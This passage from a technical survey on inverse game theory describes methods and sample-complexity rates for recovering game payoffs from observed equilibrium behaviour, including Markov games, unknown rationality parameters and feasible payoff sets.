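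Liao and colleagues therefore assume that payoffs are a linear function of $d$ known features of the actions. The payoffs are unique if and only if the equations, written in terms of the features' weights, have rank $d$. This requires $d\le A+B-2$ and rules out a constant feature, which cancels in every difference. The learner estimates both strategies from the observed action frequencies and finds the weights by least squares. The squared error, summed over all entries of the matrix, is of order $(A^2+B^2+(A+B)\log(1/\delta))/n$. If the rank is below $d$, the method returns the set of all weights that roughly fit the record, and this set approaches the true one at rate $1/\sqrt n$.

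In a Markov game, behaviour in a state depends on the Q function, which includes future payoffs, so the method works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step it fits a linear Q function to the observed frequencies and computes the value of each state. It estimates the expected value of the next state with ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. The regression predicts the estimated value of each observed next state from the features of the preceding state and pair of actions. This works because the paper assumes that transition probabilities are linear in the same features. Subtracting the discounted prediction from the Q function leaves the current payoff.

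After $T$ episodes, the largest error in any payoff is of order $S(A+B)/\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, terms for the number of features and constants that depend on the game. The guarantee requires that players at equilibrium visit every state at every step with at least some fixed probability, and that their play varies enough to separate all the features. It also requires a minimum number of episodes, which grows as the inverse square of the smallest action probability. For example, consider a game with 10 states, 10 steps and four actions per player, in which players reach each state with probability at least 5% at every step and choose each action with probability at least 1%. With δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 115 million episodes.

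A second version drops the requirement on states by assuming that the strategies follow a formula with few parameters. The learner fits these parameters by maximum likelihood. The error is averaged over the states that players visit and also falls as $1/\sqrt T$.

Simulations suggest that recovering payoffs is harder than reproducing behaviour. In a game with four states, five actions per player and six steps, raising the sample size from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the error in the predicted strategies by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that the rate implies. The error in the payoffs fell by a factor of only 1.7, and this is the error that matters for finding a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

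If players respond strongly to payoffs, the learner can copy their strategies. In a one-state game at an entropy-regularised equilibrium, the amounts the two players could gain by changing strategy sum to at most $\log(AB)/\eta$. With four actions each, this bound is 0.03 for η = 100. For η = 0.5, the value in the simulations, it is 5.5, which is uninformative because the gains cannot sum to more than 1 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

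### Unknown rationality and sets of payoffs

The method of Liao and colleagues takes η as known. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, extend an earlier version of it to unknown η. Behaviour depends only on η times the payoffs, so careful players with little at stake behave the same as careless players with a lot at stake. To fix the scale, Virk and colleagues assume that the length of the weight vector is known. If the rank condition holds and play is not uniform, they recover both the weights and η with errors of order $1/\sqrt n$. For Markov games, their theorem assumes known transition probabilities. They tested estimated ones only in simulations, where the payoff error was about the same.

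In a one-state experiment with 10,000 observations and weights of length 1, the method had an error of 0.12. The error rose to 0.50 when η was assumed to be twice its true value, and to 1.04 when it was assumed to be half. These are almost exactly the errors that come from halving or doubling all the payoffs. Rescaling the payoffs this way changes the game value but not the Nash equilibria, so a learner can find equilibrium strategies without knowing η. The learner still needs the scale to interpret ε in terms of the original payoffs.

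*Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) drops both the entropy model and the features. It considers one-state games in which the players are at a Nash equilibrium, and estimates the set of all payoff matrices consistent with this. The set is always large and includes the matrix of zeros, for which every pair of strategies is an equilibrium, so the set is useful mainly in combination with other knowledge about the game.

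Even this set can be impossible to learn. If a player never chooses an action, the action may be much worse than the others. If the player chooses it once in a billion rounds, it must be exactly as good, and no realistic record can tell the two cases apart. Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that every action in use has a probability of at least $\pi_{\min}$. With $k$ actions per player, the number of observations that brings the estimated set within ε of the true one is then of order

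$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\pi_{\min}}+\frac{k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no method can do better. If the players are only at an α-Nash equilibrium, the learner can do without $\pi_{\min}$, but for small ε the second term grows by a factor of 1/α. For 50 actions, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and $\pi_{\min}=0.001$, the formula for exact equilibria gives about 8,300 observations. With α = 0.01 instead, the second term alone is 530,000.
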